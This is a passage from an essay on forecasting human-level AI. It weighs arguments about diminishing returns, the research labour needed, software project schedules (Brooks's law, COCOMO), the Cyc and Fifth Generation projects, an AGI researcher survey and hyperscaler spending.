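Even if someone builds an AI that is better than its designers at designing AI, further progress could be slow. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Calculating exactly how a molecule behaves is impractical if it has more than a few electrons. Even with the fastest and least accurate approximate methods, the work grows with the square of the molecule's size.

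Naam asks what would happen if designing a smarter mind took disproportionately more work. His figures follow if the work is the square of the intelligence aimed at and every generation gets the same amount of time. In this example, the human team as a whole has an intelligence of 1 and does 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. In the same time, the AI, which is twice as capable, does 8 units. This is enough to build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8, a gain of roughly 40%. That successor does about 11.3 units and builds an AI with an intelligence of 3.4, a gain of 19%. The sequence levels off at 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI.

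The result depends heavily on how steeply the work rises with intelligence. If the work is proportional to intelligence raised to the power *p*, the same calculation shows intelligence levelling off at 2 raised to the power *p*/(*p* − 1). This limit is 4 when *p* is 2, 8 when *p* is 1.5 and 2,048 when *p* is 1.1. When *p* is exactly 1, there is no limit, and intelligence doubles with each generation. Naam chose a *p* of 2 by analogy with chemistry, and nobody has measured *p* for minds.

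The calculation also assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch. In practice, developers keep most of what their predecessors built. If each generation instead adds its work to the total, the limit disappears.

| Generation | Intelligence if each AI starts from scratch | Intelligence if each AI adds to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Third | 3.4 | 5.1 |
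| Fourth | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 8.6 |

In the right-hand column intelligence keeps rising, but by less than 2 each time, so there is still no explosion. Naam's main conclusion still holds after the correction, as long as the square is right and the amount of labour depends only on how intelligent each AI is. Developers could also add labour by running many copies of an AI. Ten copies might do up to ten times the work, but they would need ten times the hardware.

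His other evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran better design software. Chips improved at a steady rate, without explosive growth. This is a fair reason not to expect every feedback loop to explode, but steady doubling is much faster than the growth in either column of the table. Intel could add engineers and money as well as better computers, so we can't infer from its history how steeply the difficulty rises.

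All this concerns the time after AI has overtaken its designers. Naam had other reasons to expect slow progress before then: nobody really knew how to build such a system, companies had little incentive to try, and a sentient machine would raise ethical problems that put investors off. The point about incentives now looks weak, since several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build AGI. Naam was writing about machines with feelings and opinions of their own, though. He expected strong demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions without being sentient, and today's assistants are close to that. But a system doesn't have to be sentient to do the full range of intellectual work, so a lack of demand for sentience is no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late.

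### Thirty person-years or a million

The smallest estimate comes from *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He expects it to come from a new kind of AI that works more like the brain. Once this kind of AI does anything impressive, such as helping with AI research or opening up large new markets, he guesses that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and development. The low end is zero because a single training run might pass both points. In 2021, he had allowed three to six years for turning a newly found algorithm into a large-scale system.

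Byrnes believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Its design fits in the genome, and people have used the same brain to invent farming, science and computers. A person can learn industrial design with the brain they already have. Byrnes expects that an AI with a similar algorithm could learn new jobs in the same way, so companies would no longer need to do most of the work they now do to adapt AI to each one.

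He also puts the starting point very late. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. Byrnes's new AI would have to learn more as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work, but he thinks getting it well beyond that takes little more. It could have more simulated neurons, run faster, or exist in many copies that share what they learn. If developers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood how the brain works in outline.

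This estimate covers only the last stretch. The search for the algorithm has already taken decades and billions of dollars, and Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He thinks it would take at most two years to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, so on his view, finding the algorithm will take nearly all of the remaining time.

He contrasts his figure, which implies a very different workforce, with the "millions of person-years" he reads in AI 2027, the scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

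| Work | Workforce | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 person-years | 10 people | 3 years |
| 30 person-years | 15 people | 2 years |
| 1 million person-years | 10,000 people | 100 years |
| 1 million person-years | 1 million people | 1 year |
| 1 million person-years | Equivalent of 50,000 people, each working 30 times faster | 8 months |

Nobody can hire and train a million AI researchers within a year, and even if someone could, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for one another's results. A forecast that human-level AI will take a million person-years of work but arrive within the next few years therefore assumes that AI systems will do nearly all of that work.

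AI 2027 does assume this, and the last row uses its figures. In March 2027 the scenario's leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. They do 1.5 million person-years of programming a year, or 750,000 by September. The company then has 300,000 copies of a better model that think at about 50 times human speed. Counting each copy as one fast person, they add 15 million person-years a year, or 1.25 million a month. The total passes two million within about a month, so Byrnes's "millions" fairly describes the labour in the scenario.

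But not all of that labour is necessary in the scenario. The first workforce improves algorithms only about four times faster than usual, because programming isn't the company's only constraint. The second improves them about fifty times faster, limited mainly by a shortage of computing power for experiments. Six months at four times the usual speed and three months at fifty times come to about 14 and a half years of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress takes 1,000 researchers, this is about 14,500 person-years, which is nearly 500 times Byrnes's upper figure but far less than millions. Much of the difference between 14,500 and the millions is work that AI systems do while experiments, rather than labour, limit progress.

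### Objections to the smallest estimate

Several people who discussed Byrnes's post thought that a simple core could still take years to develop. One pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet researchers needed many years to bring them this far. Byrnes asked for a list of the improvements that had made language models more efficient, then studied the question himself. In a July 2026 note, he concluded that the usual story of many small gains over many years is somewhat misleading. He attributes whatever truth it has to language models' dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share.

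Another objection is that evolution mostly keeps changes that are useful when they appear, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of improvements that each helped on its own. If there are 20, an AI with ten might already be useful while its developers still had ten to find. If each of those took ten people one year, the remaining work would be 100 person-years, more than three times Byrnes's upper figure.

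A reader who defended Byrnes compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Inventors developed the engine step by step from cruder ones that worked, but a copy built piece by piece may not move until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly answered that a half-finished copy of the brain's algorithm would do nothing beyond what language models can already do, so nobody would find it impressive, and his count of person-years would not yet have begun.

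That reply defends the estimate partly by definition, because the count of remaining work begins only when a new kind of AI impresses people. As language models improve, the new AI has to do more to impress anyone, so it will be closer to superintelligence when the count begins, and less work will be left to count. Progress in language models up to late 2026 has therefore made a low figure more plausible but less informative about the total work.

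The most detailed criticism concerned computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level system, though he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. His critic expected the first useful version to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Companies with large data centres could train this inefficient version more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The inefficient version could already automate large parts of AI research, so progress would be more gradual and many more people would have time to notice it.

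Byrnes used Go to show how quickly a self-taught program passes the human level. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best, while the total computation used grew less than threefold. The critic thought this run misleading, partly because the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If the skilled system runs on one GPU, 300 would be a modest purchase. But if it needs 10,000, the next step could take three million, and hardware would be the limiting factor even if no design work remained.

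They also disagreed about whether developers should train a brain-like system to imitate people. The critic expected developers to also train it on human text, which would make early versions useful sooner. Byrnes thought this would do more harm than good. He argued that when a person hears a remark she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, and that a habit of repeating it in similar situations wouldn't help her learn. The critic replied that developers only need to find some way to benefit from human data and don't have to copy how people learn. Language models are some evidence for the critic's view, because developers already train them with a combination of imitation and trial and error.

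### Whether language models need another discovery

Much of this disagreement is about whether language models can reach human-level AI through further improvements of the usual kind. Byrnes argues that imitation is naturally limited to what people already know. He also points out that groups of people can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without any outside intelligence assigning the tasks and keeping the work on course. In 2025 he thought existing AI was nowhere near this, and by October 2026 no publicly known system had done it.

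Byrnes gives language as another example. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no common language created a new sign language with its own grammar. He says that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it on its own. He is probably right about models trained to imitate, but the claim doesn't extend to neural networks in general. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel rewarded groups of simple artificial agents for reaching goals together in a simulated world. Without human examples to imitate, the agents developed a small vocabulary and combined its symbols in consistent ways, though the result was far simpler than a human language.

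Training on problems whose answers a computer can check gives language models a way to go beyond human knowledge, at least in mathematics and programming, and their original work in mathematics suggests that they can do so. Running a company for its first ten years is much harder to turn into a training problem, because the result takes years to arrive and nobody can repeat the attempt thousands of times. Byrnes's doubts are therefore more convincing for long real-world projects than for intellectual work in general. He expected events to settle the question "quite soon", and the evidence since then has mostly counted against him where computers can check answers.

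If he is right that language models will fall short, human-level AI will have to wait until someone finds an alternative. One commenter saw no good reason to expect one within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without success. Another replied that human-scale experiments had only recently become affordable. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Even so, he gave human-level AI only about a 20% chance within ten years if progress in language models stalled.

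Language models might also help researchers find the approach that replaces them. Byrnes expects them to help in the way that search engines and programming tools do, without changing the nature of the work. His critics think language models could do much of the research themselves before they reach any limit. If so, a forecaster could accept that another discovery is needed and still expect human-level AI soon.

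## What large software projects show about schedules

Forecasters who can't list the missing ideas can still compare human-level AI with large finished software projects. Goertzel used this comparison to explain why nobody had built AGI. He argued that a word processor or an operating system takes hundreds of person-years, and that a general AI must be more complicated than either. Yet no AGI project had ever had a comparable staff. If he is right, the lack of results is weak evidence that AGI is very hard, because nobody has put in even the effort that ordinary commercial software needs.

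"Hundreds" was a cautious figure for an operating system. Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360, estimated that the project took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak.

In 1950, Alan Turing made a similar estimate for a thinking machine. He guessed that its program would need about a billion binary digits, and that a programmer could write about a thousand a day. Sixty programmers could therefore finish in fifty years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that this comes to only 3,000 programmer-years, a tiny fraction of the work that has gone into many of today's software systems. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple "child" program and teaching it the rest.

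### Lanier's case that software lags behind chips

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, expected software to hold AI back no matter how fast chips became. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by Edge in September 2000, he described a "reverse Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Lanier thought that as chips improved, software became slower and more bloated, which used up the gains.

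His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Ten years earlier the job had taken an hour, but on his new, much faster laptop it had to run overnight. One reason was that the work often grows faster than the data. If the time needed rises with the square of the amount of data, 100 times as much data takes 10,000 times as long, so a machine 100 times faster still takes 100 times as long as before. Another reason was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, so the processor had to wait for data.

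Lanier also thought that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program from running. As a program grows, more of it is old code, and programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Under time pressure, they take shortcuts that make the problem worse for later programmers. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve hardware fast enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements. He left open whether the cause was human error or something in the nature of software.

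Lanier later contrasted brittle software with biology. The programmer Eric Raymond objected in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a single mutation in certain genes can drastically change a fruit fly's body, and that DNA and digital media both depend on error-correcting codes that sometimes fail. This weakens the contrast, but it doesn't make large programs any easier to write.

The evidence on algorithms counts more strongly against Lanier. On the tasks Grace studied, better algorithms had contributed at least half as much as better hardware, so software improves quickly where people can measure what they want from it. Lanier's complaint applies better to systems with many parts and a long history. He also allowed for some progress in speech recognition and translation, where developers were replacing handwritten rules with programs that learn from examples.

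### Why a late project can't simply hire more people

If AGI needs thousands of person-years of work, a rich company might not be able to speed it up by hiring everyone at once. Fred Brooks wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, but newcomers do need time to become productive.

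In one of Brooks's examples, three people plan to finish a job in four months, but the first month's work takes them two months, leaving nine person-months of work. If the three carry on alone, they finish at the end of the fifth month. If their manager instead hires two more people at the end of the second month, and one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people do planned work that month. That leaves seven person-months for a team of five. They finish about 4.4 months after the start, so hiring still seems to help.

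But the team also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, throw away some finished work and test the result for longer. If this extra work takes three person-months, the five people have ten person-months left and finish at the end of the fifth month, when the original three would have. If it takes more, hiring has made the project later. Brooks expected managers to respond to further delays by hiring again. In a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, he predicted that the program would be worse and finished later than if managers had given the original three a new deadline.

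Adding people to a project also adds communication work. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty people form 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs. The *Brooks's Law* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, states that the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of that number.

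If communication between each pair of people on a project takes 2% of one person's time, a team of ten loses the equivalent of 0.9 people and does the work of about nine. A team of fifty loses 24.5 and does the work of about 25, while a team of a hundred loses 99 and does the work of one.

Managers avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. If fifty people work in five teams of ten, and only the five team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 1,225 to 235. This works if somebody has already decided how the teams' parts will fit together, which is often the unsolved problem in AGI design. The law also has exceptions among large open-source projects. Thousands of people contribute to Linux, an operating system that anyone may modify, and most of them never need to talk to one another.

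A small team can avoid most coordination but may take too long. Brooks imagined doing OS/360 with ten people, each seven times as productive as an average programmer, and assumed that easier communication would multiply their productivity by another seven. The 5,000 person-years of work would still take them ten years, and he asked whether anyone would want the product by then.

### A formula for effort and time

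The best-known formula for software schedules is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. Boehm directed software research at the aerospace company TRW and fitted the formula to 63 past projects. The basic version needs only the length of the program and the type of project. Boehm used the term "embedded" for projects under tight constraints from hardware, regulations or other software, such as the control system of an aircraft. For these, if *S* is the number of lines in thousands,

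effort in person-months = 3.6 × *S*^1.20

time in months = 2.5 × effort^0.32

For a program of a million lines, *S* is 1,000, and *S* raised to the power 1.20 is about 3,980. The effort is therefore about 14,300 person-months, or nearly 1,200 person-years. The second formula gives a schedule of 53 months.

| Lines of code | Effort in person-months | Time in months | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
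| 10,000 | 57 | 9 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 900 | 22 | 41 |
| 1 million | 14,300 | 53 | 268 |
| 10 million | 227,000 | 129 | 1,755 |

In COCOMO, ten times as much code takes about sixteen times as much effort, because people in larger projects spend more time coordinating. But it takes only about 2.4 times as long, because the team is also larger. This is consistent with Brooks's law, which concerns people who join a late project, because COCOMO assumes that managers planned for the large team from the start.

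Boehm also estimated, in a more detailed version of COCOMO, that finishing a program in three quarters of the normal time takes 23% more effort, and he thought almost no project could go much faster than that. For a million lines, this would cut the schedule from 53 months to 40 and increase the average team from 268 people to about 440. If Boehm was right, hiring even more people would probably not bring the time much below 40 months.

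The exact figures are doubtful. Most of Boehm's projects had fewer than 100,000 lines, so the last two rows of the table go far beyond most of his evidence. In 1987 Chris Kemerer, who studied software costs, tested the model on 15 business programs without adjusting it and found that its effort estimates were off by about 600% on average. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so the largest errors must have been overestimates.

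Microsoft's Windows NT is another check on COCOMO. Its first version had four to five million lines of code. For 4.5 million lines, COCOMO's estimate is about 7,300 person-years of work over 95 months. Microsoft took less than five years, from late 1988 to July 1993. It had at most about 200 developers and 140 testers, so the total effort was under 1,600 person-years. Boehm's constants for the easiest kind of project lower the estimate to about 1,400 person-years, which is close to the real effort, but lengthen the schedule to 100 months. COCOMO can therefore be wrong about the schedule by a factor of nearly two, even when it is roughly right about the effort.

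Developers usually underestimate how much work software will take. Projects take on average about 30% more effort than estimated, and the estimates haven't improved over the years. When developers give a range and are 90% sure that the true effort lies inside it, they are right only 60 to 70% of the time. These figures are for familiar kinds of software. Hyperon's alpha, which had no close precedent, took nearly five times as long as its developers had planned.

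COCOMO is hard to apply to human-level AI mainly because nobody knows how many lines of code it would have. The model gives 4.4 years for a million lines and almost eleven years for ten million. The first figure falls within Byrnes's estimate of three to six years for turning an algorithm into a large-scale system, but the agreement means little because the million is just a round number.

### Cyc's two thousand person-years

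One AGI project, Cyc, eventually received as much labour as a large commercial program. It was the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a machine common sense by writing down what people know.

AM, a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules for combining them and judging the results. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but then stopped finding interesting concepts. A later program that could also invent new rules had a similar problem. Lenat concluded that a machine needs a large stock of knowledge before it can continue learning by itself. He started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had founded in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

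*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode the contents of a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with the common sense that its writers took for granted. One example is a pair of sentences about Napoleon's death on St Helena and Wellington's sadness. To connect them, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive and that news of famous people travels, so he would have heard. Cyc's staff had to enter all such facts by hand, in a form the program could reason with.

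The three researchers first planned to encode about 400 articles themselves, as different from one another as possible. Ten to fifty less trained people would then add the other 99% by copying the most similar existing entry and changing the details. An entry for tigers, for example, could start as a copy of the one for lions. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day and 200 working days a year, encoding them would take 150 person-years. Thirty people could do it in five years, which fitted the planned period of 1988 to 1993.

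The Cyc estimate resembled an ordinary software estimate, but it depended on a guess about how much new knowledge each article would require. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only one new entry for every ten articles. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need about 3,000 more entries. At two dozen entries per article, they would need 720,000. Lenat and colleagues wrote that they might have to rethink the whole project if they could not reach an early milestone. They had also found that working from a detailed specification, the standard method in software, was of little use in AI.

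They even planned for the coordination problem that Brooks had described. Fifty people might use the same term in slightly different ways, so the program would check each new entry against the existing definitions and warn anyone who had misused a term.

Five years into the Cyc project, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that it might be finished in another five, but it went on for more than thirty. The table combines the 1985 plan with the progress Lenat reported in a 1995 article also called *CYC*, a 2002 press account, and the totals in Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, which neonvagabond.xyz reproduces.

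| Year | Person-years | What they paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 plan | 150, for data entry alone | Most of a one-volume encyclopedia |
| 1995 | About 100 | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million handmade rules and facts |
| 2002 | 600 | $60 million spent in total |
| 2025 | 2,000 | About 30 million rules and facts, $200 million spent in total |

When the planned decade ended, Lenat's Cyc team had used about 100 person-years, which was within its estimate. Most of the other 1,900 person-years came afterwards, when the expected breakthrough did not happen. Cyc's schedule slipped mainly because finishing the listed tasks didn't produce the result Lenat had predicted, whereas ordinary software schedules slip because known tasks take longer than planned.

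Lenat had also expected data entry to become much easier, because a system that knows more can learn more. Each person-year produced about 10,000 rules and facts up to 1995, and about 15,000 from then until 2025. Raw counts are a crude measure, since one entry may be far more useful than another, but a 50% gain in thirty years does not look like learning that accelerates by itself.

Cyc did find customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could use it to find patients for clinical studies by typing a question in ordinary English, and it explained its choices. In a test on insider dealing, it linked two people because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. Liu found that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as IBM and Oracle also offered,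 and he found no sign of general intelligence.

In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Lenat's aim but did not expect anyone to adopt Cyc as it stood. He argued that machines still had to represent and reason about common sense, and that language models lacked it. Language models have since become much better at such reasoning, and they easily answer questions like the one about Wellington, although nobody entered the facts for them. Marcus may still be right that explicit reasoning would make a system more reliable, but writing down common sense by hand no longer looks necessary.

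Cyc fits poorly with Goertzel's comparison. It took two thousand person-years, well above the "hundreds" he said commercial programs take, but did not produce AGI. He could reply that Cyc averaged only about fifty people over forty years and lacked the other kinds of learning his own designs include. Both points are true, but they also weaken his argument, because they imply that a comparable number of person-years is of little use without the right design.

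### Written and learned complexity

COCOMO and Cyc both assume that people write down most of what makes the system work. In a neural network, most of the complexity is in the parameters, or weights, which a short program adjusts during training. At 16 binary digits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters contain 2.8 trillion digits. Training set them in weeks, whereas Turing's sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, would have needed about 128,000 years. Many of those digits are probably redundant, but no plausible correction would make writing them by hand practical.

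The program that trains a network can be very short. nanoGPT, by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a network like the smallest version of GPT-2 in about 600 lines. His later project nanochat trains a small model from raw text into a working chatbot in about 8,000 lines. Both rely on PyTorch, which has more than a million lines. Claude Code had about 512,000 lines when its source became public in 2026, fewer than the 600,000 Goertzel mentioned.

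| Program | Approximate lines of code |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT, model and training program | 600 |
| nanochat, from raw text to chatbot | 8,000 |
| Claude Code, a product built around a model | 500,000 |
| Windows NT, first version | 4–5 million |
| Linux kernel, 2025 | 40 million |

COCOMO's estimate for 600 lines of code is two person-months of work, finished in about three months. This may be reasonable for an expert who already knows what to write, but the field needed decades to learn that. The formula covers only implementation, and even a short program may depend on a vast amount of earlier research. Estimating the date of human-level AI from the length of its code would therefore leave out most of the work.

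Learned systems are also less brittle in Lanier's sense. Developers routinely round the parameters of a large language model from 16 bits to four, and the model usually loses only a little accuracy. Changing that much of an ordinary program would break it. But this tolerance makes some mistakes harder to find. A faulty training program may run to the end and produce a model slightly worse than it should have been, and nobody can tell from the result which line is wrong.

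The software around the model is as brittle as any other. While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive learned systems of its time, its engineers traced several apparently unrelated faults to one error in a PyTorch routine for adding up numbers, which they had not written themselves. Lanier described this kind of problem with inherited code.

In 2015, Google engineers led by David Sculley estimated that at most 5% of the code in a mature machine-learning product might do the learning, while the rest connects it to everything else. They also warned that changing anything in such a system changes everything, because a small change in one kind of data may alter how much the model relies on all the others. This is another form of Goertzel's integration problem, though developers can often deal with it by retraining the model.

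Preparing data and building training environments are also large engineering jobs. Developers have to collect the text for a training run, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and decide how much of each kind to use. For later training on problems that a computer can check, they need environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with automatic scoring. An environment for a spreadsheet job may need a working copy of the spreadsheet program, realistic files and a scoring program that the model can't cheat. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Even if actual spending was lower, the cost of this work is closer to that of an operating system than to that of a 600-line program.

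### The size of the teams

AI companies seldom publish the training code of their leading models or the number of people who worked on it, but author lists give a rough measure of team size. The AlexNet paper has three authors, the transformer paper eight and the GPT-3 paper 31. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 people, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 more than 3,000. These lists include some people who contributed only a little and omit others, such as those who built the data centres. Companies have also become more generous with credit. Even so, growth from three to more than 3,000 probably reflects a large increase in staff.

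The number of people needed to repeat earlier work has fallen. In April 2025 Altman asked members of the GPT-4.5 team how few people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. They guessed five to ten, although GPT-4.5 itself had taken hundreds. By then OpenAI had the software, data and knowledge that the original GPT-4 team had lacked. The teams that built the newest models are therefore a better guide to how many people the next system will need, because they had to solve new problems.

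Goertzel's point about staff shortages was fair when AGI projects consisted of a few dozen people. It no longer holds for companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which employ thousands and say they are trying to build AGI. If those companies fail, a shortage of programmers will be a poor explanation. The argument can still apply to designs like Goertzel's own, which have never had that many people working on them.

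A finished general AI may well have to be more complicated than an operating system, as he claims, but people don't have to write all of it themselves. COCOMO can help estimate how long the parts they do write will take, as long as a forecaster counts only the new code. Suppose a design needs a million lines of supporting software. A team starting from nothing would need 53 months by Boehm's formula. If 900,000 lines that fit the design already exist, writing the other 100,000 would take 22 months. Developers of the first reasoning models could reuse nearly everything, while Hyperon's developers had to write their own language and database. The saving may be even larger now that programmers can give AI systems whole jobs, such as porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code.

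Brooks's law still applies to the parts that people write, especially to a new design whose components have to fit together. A similar limit applies to training, where a thousand extra engineers can build more test environments at once but can't start a round before the previous one finishes.

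## What extra money speeds up and what it does not

Hiring more programmers often doesn't shorten a project, but money can also buy machines and pay several teams to try different designs. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked AGI specialists how much sooner human-level AI would arrive if the field had far more money. Most didn't expect the extra money to help much.

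### The AGI-09 survey

The three researchers surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Most of the others came from independent AI organisations and technology companies. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as a human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing the human level. For each milestone they gave a best estimate and the dates by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it. They also estimated how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Part of the method came from climate science. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, Baum (2010) says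 his main model was a 2006 study that collected experts' judgments about how airborne particles affect the climate.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that, assuming no extra money, the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Imagining extra funding moved the forecasts by only a few years. The sum was meant to be $100 billion, but a typing error made it $1 billion on some questionnaires. A hundredfold difference should affect the forecasts, but 21 participants are too few to split into two groups and compare.

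Many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and that large budgets would not produce such breakthroughs. Many also feared that sponsors would choose the wrong projects. One argued that developers build AGI with tools made from earlier tools, and that the tools need time to mature even in a crash programme. Several thought massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. They favoured modest grants for many groups with different approaches.

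Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the participants would have benefited most from the money. But a sponsor with $100 billion a year might have brought in much larger rivals or backed a single design, and most of the people at a small conference would then have lost influence. One participant worried that massive funding would help a field suppress dissenting views.

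AI Impacts pointed out that people who attend an AGI conference tend to expect AGI early, which could have affected their answers about money as well as dates. Someone who expects a milestone in ten years can't predict that extra money would bring it forward by more than ten years, but someone who expects it in a century can. The survey is therefore better evidence of why AGI researchers distrusted large budgets than of how many years a large budget would save.

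### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Several participants said well-funded projects with a single approach had failed before, citing Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982, after three years of study and well over a hundred committee meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a professor at Keio University, of the project's plan and budget.

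The ministry wanted computers that could reason with stored knowledge. They would use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the conclusions. The planned prototype would have about a thousand processors working in parallel and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An ordinary workstation of the time made about 100,000 a second.

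| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | 8 billion yen |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 billion yen |
| Final | 1989–1992 | Complete prototype | About 25 billion yen |

The team began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that it had no basic means of doing several things at once, which a parallel machine requires. They had to invent a new language before they could develop the parallel hardware and its software side by side. Even so, the project took eleven years instead of the planned ten, a much smaller overrun than those of Cyc or Hyperon.

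Evaluators who knew the field praised the engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, admired the team's use of logic to design both machines and software, and the large gains from parallel processing. Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose work had influenced the project's language, agreed that the team had reached its technical goals. But he had hoped that it would also prove logic programming superior, and it hadn't. He thought this was mainly because the team had developed its applications in an artificial setting, without the people who would need them.

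A June 1992 New York Times report, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was harsher. It described a $400 million project that had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Over the project's ten years, the industry had moved in another direction, and cheaper general-purpose computers had overtaken the project's special machines. Much of the software ran properly only on those machines, so the government had to pay for two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary ones. The newspaper did count as a benefit the hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers the project had trained.

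The Fifth Generation project supports the fear that sponsors will fund the wrong thing. It produced what its planners had specified, roughly on time, but the plan was a poor guess about where computing was going. The project is much weaker evidence about the effect of the survey's $100 billion a year, because it was so much smaller. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project therefore spent about $38 million a year, less than a two-thousandth of the survey's figure. If all 100 engineers stayed for eleven years, they did 1,100 person-years of work, about half as much as Cyc's staff. A sponsor with $100 billion a year could have paid for hundreds of such projects at once, each with a different approach, and still had most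 of the money left.

### Goertzel's "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel blamed the lack of AGI partly on a shortage of money. He expected the shortage to end with an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so impressive that governments and companies would start to spend heavily on AGI. The name refers to the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, which led the United States to spend far more on space technology.

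ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fits Goertzel's prediction fairly well, although most of the money went to language models rather than to designs like his. If investors wait for a demonstration, developers have to produce it with whatever they can raise beforehand, and large budgets can speed up only what comes after it. The people Goertzel surveyed also thought that something other than money had to come first, so his view was closer to theirs than it first appears.

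### What the largest companies spent

The money arrived over time. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as buildings and computers.

| Year | Capital spending by hyperscalers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
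| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026, including an estimate for the last months | $777 billion |

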